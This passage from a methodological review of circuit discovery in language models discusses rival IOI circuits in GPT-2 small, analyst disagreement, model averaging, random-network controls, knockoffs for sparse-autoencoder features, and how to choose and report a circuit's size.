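Chen and colleagues searched for rival circuits deliberately. Besides rewarding task performance and penalising open gates, the loss for their learned masks pushes the rest of the network to fail once the circuit is gone. After finding one circuit, R, they add another term to the loss for the next run:

overlap penalty = λ × (expected number of R's edges with open gates) / k

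The penalty is now larger for reusing an edge from R than for using a new one. It implies a prior that includes each edge independently, with a lower probability for edges in R, so the prior no longer depends on size alone.

For IOI, the 1,158-edge circuit and a second one of 1,289 edges both got every test sentence right. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The Jeffreys size prior favours the smaller circuit by about 425 nats, which amounts to certainty, although both circuits have the same test accuracy.

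Without the overlap penalty, the circuits found by two runs from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. Chen and colleagues warn that researchers could mistake this overlap for stability. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits found with the penalty overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%.

The two IOI circuits are less independent than their 4.1% overlap suggests. Their overlap in whole heads and MLPs is 64.2%, compared with about 54% expected by chance, so they largely connect the same parts in different ways. Removing the smaller circuit from the network also leaves 93% of the larger one's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%, about the same as guessing between two names. Either the larger circuit depends on some of the 96 shared edges, or the network's other remaining edges interfere with it. Either way, the larger circuit does not take over when the smaller one is removed.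 *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for how models represent whether something is alive. In each of four models, repeating the search after deleting the selected circuit found no strong compact replacement.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. They take the small intersection as evidence against a common core. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common and would cover about 14,300 edges, so the searches do repeatedly select the same parts of the graph. A circuit of 11 edges, built from such intersections, got over 90% of sentences right.

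### The three-edge circuit

An exhaustive search within those 11 edges found three that together get 86.7% of sentences right without any other edges. They run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value input of one head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of them from the otherwise intact network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing, so the network usually ranked the wrong name higher.

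Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the three edges is indispensable, which is true of each edge in the full network. But the three form a single chain, so removing any one of them breaks the three-edge circuit. They also look hard to replace as a group, since a search that had to avoid all three found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task.

It did find good circuits without them when Chen and colleagues split the task by word order. In half the sentences the right name comes first ("Mary and John … John gave"), and in the other half it comes second. Within either half, though, a circuit can succeed by always copying the name in the same position, without detecting which name repeats, so the circuits found this way may be solving an easier problem.

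Pooling prompts can hide a difference of this kind. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits found on each of two tasks and on an equal mixture of them. Only the circuit from the mixture was faithful to both tasks. A single circuit for a mixed set of prompts may therefore contain two mechanisms.

### How close a fit counts as equal

The number of rival circuits depends on the test they must pass. Accuracy on IOI measures only whether the right name scores higher than the other name. Using Bhaskar and colleagues' pruning method, Chen and colleagues compared a loss based on the right answer with the KL divergence from the full network's output. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% with the first loss and 34% with the second. Many circuits can pick the right name, but apparently fewer can reproduce the network's whole output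 distribution.

Two circuits with perfect accuracy can therefore have different values of the common score. If their KL divergences differ by 0.1 nats per prompt, 100 prompts give 10 nats of evidence for the circuit with the lower divergence, which is more than enough to decide between circuits of equal size.

*ApproxBrain* (2026) shows the same dependence in a model built from a map of real neural wiring. Its search found one smallest sufficient circuit when the tolerance on task error was 0.05, and at least three, with 148 or 149 neurons each, when the tolerance was 0.10.

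### The counting argument for rivals

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, which they call the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis. They assume that each edge contributes a fixed amount to the output, whatever else the researcher ablates, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. Suppose the output consists of D numbers, such as one logit difference for each of D prompts, and no edge changes any of them by more than B. Divide the possible totals for circuits of s edges into cells of width δ. The number of cells is at most about

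(2sB/δ + 1)^D

If there are more circuits of s edges than cells, at least two circuits must share a cell and so have nearly the same effect. If there are enough circuits per cell, some pair in the same cell must also have few edges in common. If the network's preferred answer also leads by more than twice the largest change that a circuit makes to any logit, both circuits give the network's answer.

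The argument makes rivals plausible, but its additivity assumption conflicts with the large interactions among IOI heads that Gong and colleagues measured. Sharing a cell also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, which two broken circuits can do as well. The proof gets agreement with the network by assuming that the circuits' outputs stay close to the network's.

The counting condition is also hard to meet. Among circuits of 1,158 edges in GPT-2 small, about one in a trillion overlaps a given circuit by more than 4.1%. For rivals to overlap by at most that much, the proof requires the number of cells to be less than the inverse of this fraction, or about a trillion. Even with only two cells per output, the limit is about 40 outputs, or one logit difference on each of 40 prompts. This calculation, which is not in the paper, applies the proof's inequality to the full edge graph.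 The experiments are much better evidence than the theorem that rival circuits exist.

### What a second analyst would report

Mahale asked whether two competent analysts studying the same behaviour would describe its circuit the same way. The study pre-registered its analysis plan before the main experiment. It varied the search objective, the ablation method, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation.

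One of the seven search objectives crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations of settings for IOI in GPT-2 small. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met its threshold. A fixed program generated a statement about each circuit, suitable for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. Each statement described the behaviour as depending mainly on early, middle or late layers, and the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed.

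The median pair of circuits overlapped by 4%. The most common statement, which applied to 41.1% of the circuits, described a distributed circuit in early layers. The next most common, which applied to 28.5%, described a sparse circuit in late layers. The table shows how often two analysts using different settings would have reported different statements.

| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
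|---|---|
| All settings free to vary | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Size left out of the statement, and circuits of equal size | 27.1% |

Differences in size therefore account for much of the disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and 60% were at one of those extremes. The interaction between the ablation method and the corrupted prompts explained 78.8% of the variance in log circuit size. The size threshold, the setting closest to a size penalty, explained only 4.1%.

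These shares depend on how widely each setting varied, and Mahale tried only three thresholds. Replacing the Jeffreys size prior with a Poisson prior would be a much larger change than switching between those thresholds. But the result is still a serious problem for anyone who hopes to determine a circuit's size by choosing the right prior. An analyst who justifies the prior in detail but uses the software's default ablation method may have overlooked the more important choice.

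The average accuracy of the circuits in this study rose with circuit size, from 51% to 95%, so the smallest ones barely did the task. The comprehensiveness metric, which usually measures how much removing a circuit harms the behaviour, ruled out only 13 of 3,960 combinations and supplied 52% of the circuits. Some of the disagreement is therefore between working and non-working circuits.

The 27.1% figure also does not hold at every circuit size. Among circuits of equal size with up to 2,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of pairs led to different statements, and none did at 5,000 or 10,000 edges. The study covers only one model and one task. Mahale pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

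### Different edges, same computation

Two months earlier, Makou and colleagues had argued that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. They grouped words into four bands by how often they appeared in the training data, then built copying prompts from each band and from a control mixture. Three samples per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, the average overlap was 37% between circuits from different bands and 39% between circuits from the same band, so most of the variation came from rerunning the search on new samples.

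Makou and colleagues tested whether edges found for only one band helped that band in particular by adding them to the edges common to all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band.

They also replaced a prompt's activations at the final position with those from a prompt in another band. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time. The models' internal representations were therefore largely interchangeable between bands.

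To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying an answer from the prompt or recalling it from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different parts of the network in six of these models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and circuits for different rules by 21%, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

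A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave results similar to those from the copying task, with 94% to 99% of the gain carrying over between bands. Both studies tested a single family of models and relied mainly on ACDC, which keeps or removes an edge at every position in the text at once. They could therefore miss two mechanisms that use the same edge at different positions.

Mahale calls this finding the strongest objection to the August study. If the circuits were all versions of one mechanism, the conflicting statements would only reflect which version each search returned. Mahale replies that pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on only 60% of sentences. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance from their accuracies and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

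However, kappa is a weak test of whether circuits share a mechanism. Two circuits that are each 95% accurate but make unrelated mistakes agree on 90.5% of sentences and have a kappa of 0. Makou and colleagues found low kappas for their own circuits (near zero within a band and 0.15 to 0.27 between bands), even though the larger models' circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. Mahale's circuits clearly differ in performance, but showing that the accurate ones use different mechanisms would require transfer tests or activation swaps.

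The two studies are compatible because Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words in the prompts, while Mahale mostly changed the method. Rerunning one method may well return versions of the same computation, but a new ablation method changes the test a circuit must pass.

### Averaging over rivals

Statisticians who have several good models often average over them, weighting each by its posterior probability. If Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits were the only candidates and had equal weight, the 96 edges they share would have an inclusion probability of 1, and the 2,255 edges found in only one circuit would have a probability of 0.5.

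The median-probability model usually includes every edge with a probability of at least one half, so here it would have all 2,351 edges, about twice as many as either circuit. Some definitions, such as the one in *Learning discrete Bayesian networks with hierarchical Dirichlet shrinkage* (2025), require more than one half and would keep only the 96 shared edges. Neither result is one of the two circuits the search found. If the weights were 51% and 49%, both definitions would select the heavier circuit. Under the Jeffreys size prior, the 425-nat difference would give the smaller circuit practically all the weight, so averaging would hide the rival.

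With three rivals the result can be worse. Suppose a behaviour needs any one of three separate chains, each with two edges, and the chains are equally probable. Every edge then has an inclusion probability of one third, so the median-probability model omits them all, as it can with copies of a single feature. Drawing each edge independently with its inclusion probability would produce at least one complete chain only 30% of the time. Readers need to know that the edges work in pairs, and a report could show this by giving a probability for each chain instead of each edge.

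Averaging works better when rival circuits share most of their necessary edges and differ in edges that can substitute for one another. In Makou and colleagues' models above 70 million parameters, the edges common to all five conditions kept only 14% to 67% of the full circuits' accuracy, so the shared core performs almost as well as the full circuits only if it also includes edges found in three or four conditions. Keeping every edge found in at least three of the five conditions resembles the median-probability model, with a threshold of 60%.

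The share of runs that select an edge is not a posterior probability, though. ACDC can return the same circuit every time just because it always tests the heads in the same order. When Chen and colleagues changed that order, the circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them. An overlap penalty distorts the shares in the opposite direction, because it pushes each new run away from edges already found.

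Even a correctly computed inclusion probability would be hard to interpret. In a causal graph, about 80% of the edges assigned a probability of 0.80 should be real (*Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data*, 2025). Researchers can check this in simulations, where one true graph exists. But Chen and colleagues' two circuits both exist in the network and both do the task, so a probability of 0.5 for an edge in only one of them is not uncertainty that more prompts could resolve.

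Averaging over rival circuits is more reliable for quantities that they all produce. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found circuits in Gemma-2-2B from two samples of prompts and used them to compute steering vectors, which are directions added to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The circuits' edges overlapped by 77% on one task and 58% on another, but the vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Circuits made of coarser components can also be more stable. With *CircuitKIT*, the software library that Seth and colleagues describe, circuits of whole nodes overlapped by 80% to 92% between random seeds.

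A researcher would do better to publish both IOI circuits, with their 96 shared edges marked, than a single list of 2,351 inclusion probabilities.

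## Testing for spurious components and reporting the choice of size

Even a well-chosen size prior can reduce only the number of spurious components that enter an explanation by chance. Components can also be spurious because any network would show them when processing the same text, or because they predict a behaviour without contributing to it.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

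*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small demonstration with BERT, an early language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The researchers passed 300 sentences from film reviews through this network and checked whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the reviewer's opinion. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the opinion better than guessing.

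A correction for the number of comparisons would probably remove the correlations, because each one is weak. The probe would still succeed, because even random weights turn different words into different activations, and words like "awful" predict a bad review. Its success is real, but it doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail.

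| Failure | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or comes from testing many candidates | More data, uncertainty estimates, a multiplicity correction |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | Reporting how poorly it fits |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Reporting all of them, or testing more kinds of intervention |
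| Mismatch of measure and claim | The measurement is not about what the paper claims | Comparison with randomised networks |

A size prior addresses only part of the first row. For non-identifiability, a preference for small circuits can even be misleading. In the paper's example, components A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If ablation sets a component to zero, A and B are each faithful on their own. A preference for small circuits rules out the pair but gives no reason to choose one component over the other. If a researcher then sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B gives 0. Only the circuit with both components gives the correct output for every intervention of this kind.

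For the mismatch problem, the paper recommends running the whole method again on B copies of the network with randomised weights. If b of the copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

With 20 randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. The researchers used 100 copies to test probes on the trained BERT. The probes predicted sentiment far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. A probe that predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160m also passed, and by the final layers it did about 25 standard deviations better than with randomised layers.

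The test suits a whole circuit better than its individual edges. With a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, testing all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small would take about 650,000 randomised networks.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar comparison for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. Some versions had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and others were the models before training. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used it to judge whether highlighted words activated the feature.

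In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. A control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance. Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words at every depth, while in trained networks, features from later layers responded to a wider range of words.

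Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score for readable explanations doesn't show that autoencoders have found something in trained networks. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing. When someone selects 40 features to explain a behaviour, many of them may merely register which word is present. Such features would reappear on new prompts and pass any multiplicity correction, because they are not chance findings.

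### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are synthetic decoys that let an analyst estimate how many useless features a selection contains. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced the version that researchers have applied to autoencoders, called Model-X knockoffs. It works as follows:

1. Generate one decoy for each feature, without looking at the outcome. Swapping any features with their decoys must leave the joint distribution of the whole collection unchanged.
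2. Fit one model to the features and decoys together, and measure the importance of each.
3. For each feature, subtract the decoy's importance from the feature's own. Call the difference W.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) is at most q, and keep the features with W ≥ t.

A useless feature is as likely to score below its decoy as above it, so the number of features with W of −t or less estimates how many useless features have W of t or more. Suppose 40 features have W of 0.2 or more and three have W of −0.2 or less. The ratio is (1 + 3)/40 = 0.1, so the threshold of 0.2 is acceptable at q = 0.1. The procedure keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of useless features among those selected, at or below q.

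Enkhbayar (2025) applied this to the smallest Pythia model in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* The candidates were the 512 most active of the 32,768 features at one layer, and the outcome was whether each of 4,096 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative. With q = 0.1, the procedure selected 129 features. The threshold formula then implies that at most 11 features lost to their decoys by at least the margin required for selection. If the assumptions hold, no more than about 13 of the 129 should be false.

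The procedure limits false inclusions, not omissions, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other three quarters of the candidates are noise or spurious correlations does not follow. Of the 512 features, 332 had a positive W and 180 did not. Useless features should split evenly between these two groups, so at least about 150 features probably carry some information about sentiment. Enkhbayar also reports that the average W of the selected features was 5.4 times the average absolute value of W among the rest. Part of that gap comes from selecting the features with the highest W. Even if all the W values were normally distributed noise, this ratio would be about two for the top quarter.

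The decoys are a more serious problem. The guarantee requires the exact distribution of the features, but Enkhbayar generated decoys from a Gaussian distribution. Autoencoder features are never negative and are zero most of the time. One of the three strongest discoveries was active on only 5% of sentences, whereas a Gaussian decoy is practically never exactly zero, so swapping a feature with its decoy would change the data noticeably. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) proves that the false discovery rate can then exceed its target by an amount proportional to the error in modelling each feature given the others. That error is unknown here, so the true rate could be well above 10%. A researcher could check by keeping the real activations, making up an outcome that depends on a few known features, and counting how many other features the procedure selects.

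Near-duplicate features also cause problems. In Enkhbayar's construction, every decoy differs from its original by the same amount, and the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix limits that amount. A single pair of near-duplicates makes that eigenvalue small, so all 512 decoys have to resemble their originals closely, which makes real features harder to detect.

Even a perfect decoy tests only association. The outcome was the opinion in the review, so a selected feature may carry information about sentiment that the network never uses, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such association scores generally cannot determine what an intervention will do. Natural prompts vary the activations only in some directions, so two networks can respond identically to all of that variation and still respond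 differently when someone pushes the activations in a new direction.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the feature that a statistical selection method ranked first barely changed this probability, but deleting the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, a gradient calculation correctly predicted the direction of such changes in 91% to 97% of cases, while a linear probe did so in only 17% to 35%.

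### What knockoffs control and what a size prior controls

Knockoffs and the Jeffreys size prior both become more lenient as evidence accumulates that many candidates matter. At q = 0.1, knockoffs allow about one more false inclusion for every ten features selected. Under the Jeffreys size prior with 512 candidates, the odds against a feature fall from 512 to 1 for the first to about 3 to 1 for the 129th.

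Knockoffs control the false discovery rate, which is an average over repeated data sets and doesn't give the probability that any particular feature matters. An inclusion probability gives this, provided the prior and the likelihood are sensible. Knockoffs require no assumption about how many features matter, but they require an accurate model of how the features vary together.

Knockoffs also avoid the Jeffreys size prior's tendency to include inert components, because a feature unrelated to the outcome has no advantage over its decoy. However, because of the 1 in the numerator, at q = 0.1 the procedure selects either no features or at least ten. Explanations smaller than that, such as the three heads that He and colleagues found sufficient for IOI, need another test.

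Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, call for multiple-testing methods to validate circuits when researchers screen thousands of neurons. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tests circuits using something close to decoy edges. It adds random edges to a circuit, then compares the effect of removing one of the circuit's own edges with the effect of removing a random one. It corrects for the number of edges tested, but its null hypothesis is that the circuit's edge matters, so the correction makes it harder to show that an edge is unnecessary, the opposite of a size prior's effect. An edge may pass this test only because there was too little data to reject the null hypothesis.

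### The faithfulness target also sets the size

Many papers choose a circuit's size by setting a target for faithfulness, and that target can affect which of two networks looks simpler. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, further trained two copies of GPT-2 small on the same billion tokens. The standard copy was trained normally, while the robust copy was trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its word embeddings. Both still preferred the right name in over 99% of IOI sentences.

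Elimadi ranked the edges with EAP-IG, kept the top d, and set the others to their values on prompts with the two names swapped. Faithfulness here is the share of the logit difference between the swapped and normal prompts that the circuit recovers.

| Edges kept | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
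| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 32,491 (all) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a target of 70%, the standard model needs fewer edges than the robust one, 512 against 1,000. The two tie at 85%. At 90% the standard model needs 4,000 edges and the robust one 1,000, and at 95% they need 16,000 and 2,000. The robust model's advantage at high targets also appeared in three other robust models and with a second training corpus. The standard model's advantage at 70% is less reliable, because with the second corpus the robust model needed fewer edges at that target too.

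The standard model gains only four points between 1,000 and 8,000 edges. By these rounded scores, raising the target from 89% to 91% raises the size from 2,000 edges to 8,000. The tested sizes are also far apart, so "16,000" means somewhere between 8,000 and 16,000.

The robust model's score falls from 0.97 to 0.92 between 2,000 and 4,000 edges. Someone who starts small and stops at the first circuit above 95% therefore reports 2,000 edges, while someone who shrinks the full network until the score first drops below 95% reports 8,000. The fall also shows that some of the added edges lower the score, probably because Elimadi ranked edges by the size of their estimated effect and ignored its sign.

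Percentages from different papers may not be on the same scale. Swapping the names roughly reverses the network's preference, so a score of 0.5 on Elimadi's scale means that the circuit has no preference, and 0.85 means that it keeps about 70% of the normal logit difference. Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of the difference, which would be about 0.93 on Elimadi's scale.

### How many prompts a claim needs

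Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a faithfulness score as an estimate of an average over a stated population of prompts and interventions. If each prompt's score lies between 0 and 1, the number of prompts needed to estimate the average to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, is

n = log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

By this bound, 738 prompts are enough to estimate a score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. With the 200 prompts that Elimadi used, the margin is about 0.10, as large as the gap between 85% and 95%. The bound is conservative, and comparisons between sizes on the same prompts are more precise than it suggests, but the second decimal place of a single score means little.

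The formula assumes that the researcher fixes n in advance, but many people check the result as it comes in and stop when it looks good. Asiaee corrects for this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, however often the researcher looks. The simplest version divides the permitted error probability among all possible stopping times, giving the nth a share proportional to 1/n². Reaching an accuracy of 0.05 this way takes about 4,200 prompts. Another version, which adapts to how much the scores vary, needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in Asiaee's experiments.

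The method also lets a researcher concentrate on suspected failures. The researcher still draws a fixed share of interventions from the original population, and weights each result to correct for how often they chose that kind of intervention, so that the average still refers to the original population. If that population is a few IOI templates, the certificate does not apply to other sentences.

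Correcting for many tests adds fairly few prompts per test, because the number required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Dividing δ by 32,491 raises the requirement from 738 prompts to about 2,800 for each edge. Most of the computation comes from testing every edge separately, which would take over 90 million runs.

Some published intervals are too narrow. Nikankin and colleagues keep an edge if its average attribution score over τ resampled sets of prompts differs from a threshold by more than 1.96σ/√τ, where σ is the standard deviation between resamples. But σ already measures the uncertainty in the edge's score. Because they divide it by √τ, adding resamples makes the test easier to pass, even though it adds no new information about the edge. With 100 resamples and a threshold of zero, about 84% of edges with no average effect would pass. Without the division, 5% would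 pass, which is still about 1,600 edges in GPT-2 small.

### A procedure for choosing and reporting a size

1. Fix the unit and the number of candidates, k, before searching, and test the circuit in the same unit. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every edge that leaves a selected component, instead of only the selected edges, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. If that happens, the reported number of edges describes a much smaller object than the one that passed the test.

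2. State whether the size preference expresses a belief about the mechanism, guards against false inclusions or saves the reader effort. If the purpose is unclear, ask whether the penalty should grow when k does. This step has failed if a paper justifies a penalty by readability and then presents the resulting inclusion probabilities as evidence about the network.

3. Plot faithfulness against size and publish the scores. Use closely spaced sizes in the range that people will read. A long flat stretch, or a curve that goes down as well as up, means that "the size needed for 90%" depends heavily on the target and the direction of the search.

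4. Compare the circuit with random circuits of the same size and with circuits from randomised networks. The random score is not always zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice tests. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, random circuits scored 86 to 94 points lower than the selected ones. A circuit that fails to beat random ones is worthless, but one that succeeds can still be half padding, because a few hundred good edges are enough to win. With randomised networks, look at the raw logit difference as well as the percentage, since a circuit can recover 90% of almost nothing.

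5. Select the circuit on one set of prompts and evaluate it on another. If 30 equally good circuits compete, the winner will on average look about two standard errors better than it is. A large drop on new prompts is the obvious sign of failure. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* gives a bad case, an IOI circuit that scored 0.07 on sentences with two people, like those used to find it, and −0.62 on sentences with three. The ablation method needs checking too. In one set of EAP-IG circuits, Geng and colleagues found that ablating with averages instead of values from other prompts raised the share of pairs that the KL divergence misranked from 24% to 46%, which is little better than tossing a coin.

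6. Repeat the search on resampled prompts and record how often each edge appears. Keep different sentence templates apart, because *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that they activate different circuits. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) calls edges stable above 90%, borderline from 50% to 90% and unstable below that, and finds that circuits become more stable with more data. If stability stays low however many prompts the researcher adds, the cause is probably rival circuits and not noise. In Makou and colleagues' study, between 27% and 79% of edges appeared in only one or two of three searches.

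7. Repeat the selection under several penalties. If the main conclusion changes within the range of penalties that a reasonable person might choose, it is a conclusion about the penalty.

Setting a frequency threshold in the sixth step is also a choice of size. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) used varied settings to collect 330 circuits for a task about years in GPT-2 small. A threshold of 10% would keep 231 edges, 30% would keep 94, and 80% would keep seven. Frequency is also only loosely related to importance. *CIRCUS* (2026) compared circuits from 25 configurations and found a correlation of 0.29 between an edge's stability and the effect of ablating it.

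### A worked case

Suppose a researcher wants a readable account of IOI in Elimadi's standard model. The unit is the edge and k is 32,491. The size preference is meant to save effort, so the penalty is the amount of faithfulness the researcher would give up to remove 1,000 edges. The next table, calculated from the published scores, shows which tested size is best at each penalty.

| Points of faithfulness given up per 1,000 edges removed | Standard model | Robust model |
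|---|---|---|
| 50 | 512 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 16,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 32,491 | 16,000 |

For the standard model, 1,000 edges is the best choice at any penalty between about 2 and 29 points, a fairly wide range. No penalty of this kind selects 4,000 edges, the size that a 90% target gives, since a fixed penalty can skip sizes that a tolerance rule would choose. (Rounding in the published scores could change some rows, particularly the one for 1 point.)

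Which model has the smaller circuit is much less settled. The standard model does at 50 and 4 points, the robust model does at 0.5 and 0.1, and the two tie between 4 and 0.5. Anyone claiming that robust training makes circuits smaller therefore needs to state the penalty or the target.

The remaining figures in this case are illustrative. Suppose 100 random sets of 1,000 edges all score below 0.05, and the best circuits of that size in 99 randomised networks recover logit differences far smaller than the trained model's. That would give a p-value of 0.01. Suppose also that the selected circuit scores 0.84 on 1,000 new prompts, with a margin of 0.04, and that 620 of its edges appear in at least half of 20 repeated searches.

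The researcher should ablate the other 380 edges and score the remaining 620 on new prompts. If the score stays near 0.84, the 380 edges were spurious, and the smaller circuit is the better explanation. If it falls to 0.5, the 380 edges probably include groups of interchangeable edges, and each search finds a different selection of them. The researcher should then keep these edges and try to identify the groups.

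In the first case, the published statement could read: "We kept 620 of 32,491 edges. On 1,000 new prompts, they recover 83% of the logit difference between normal and name-swapped prompts, with a margin of 4 points. We chose this size for readability, not as an estimate of how many edges the network uses. Recovering 98% may require up to 16,000 edges."
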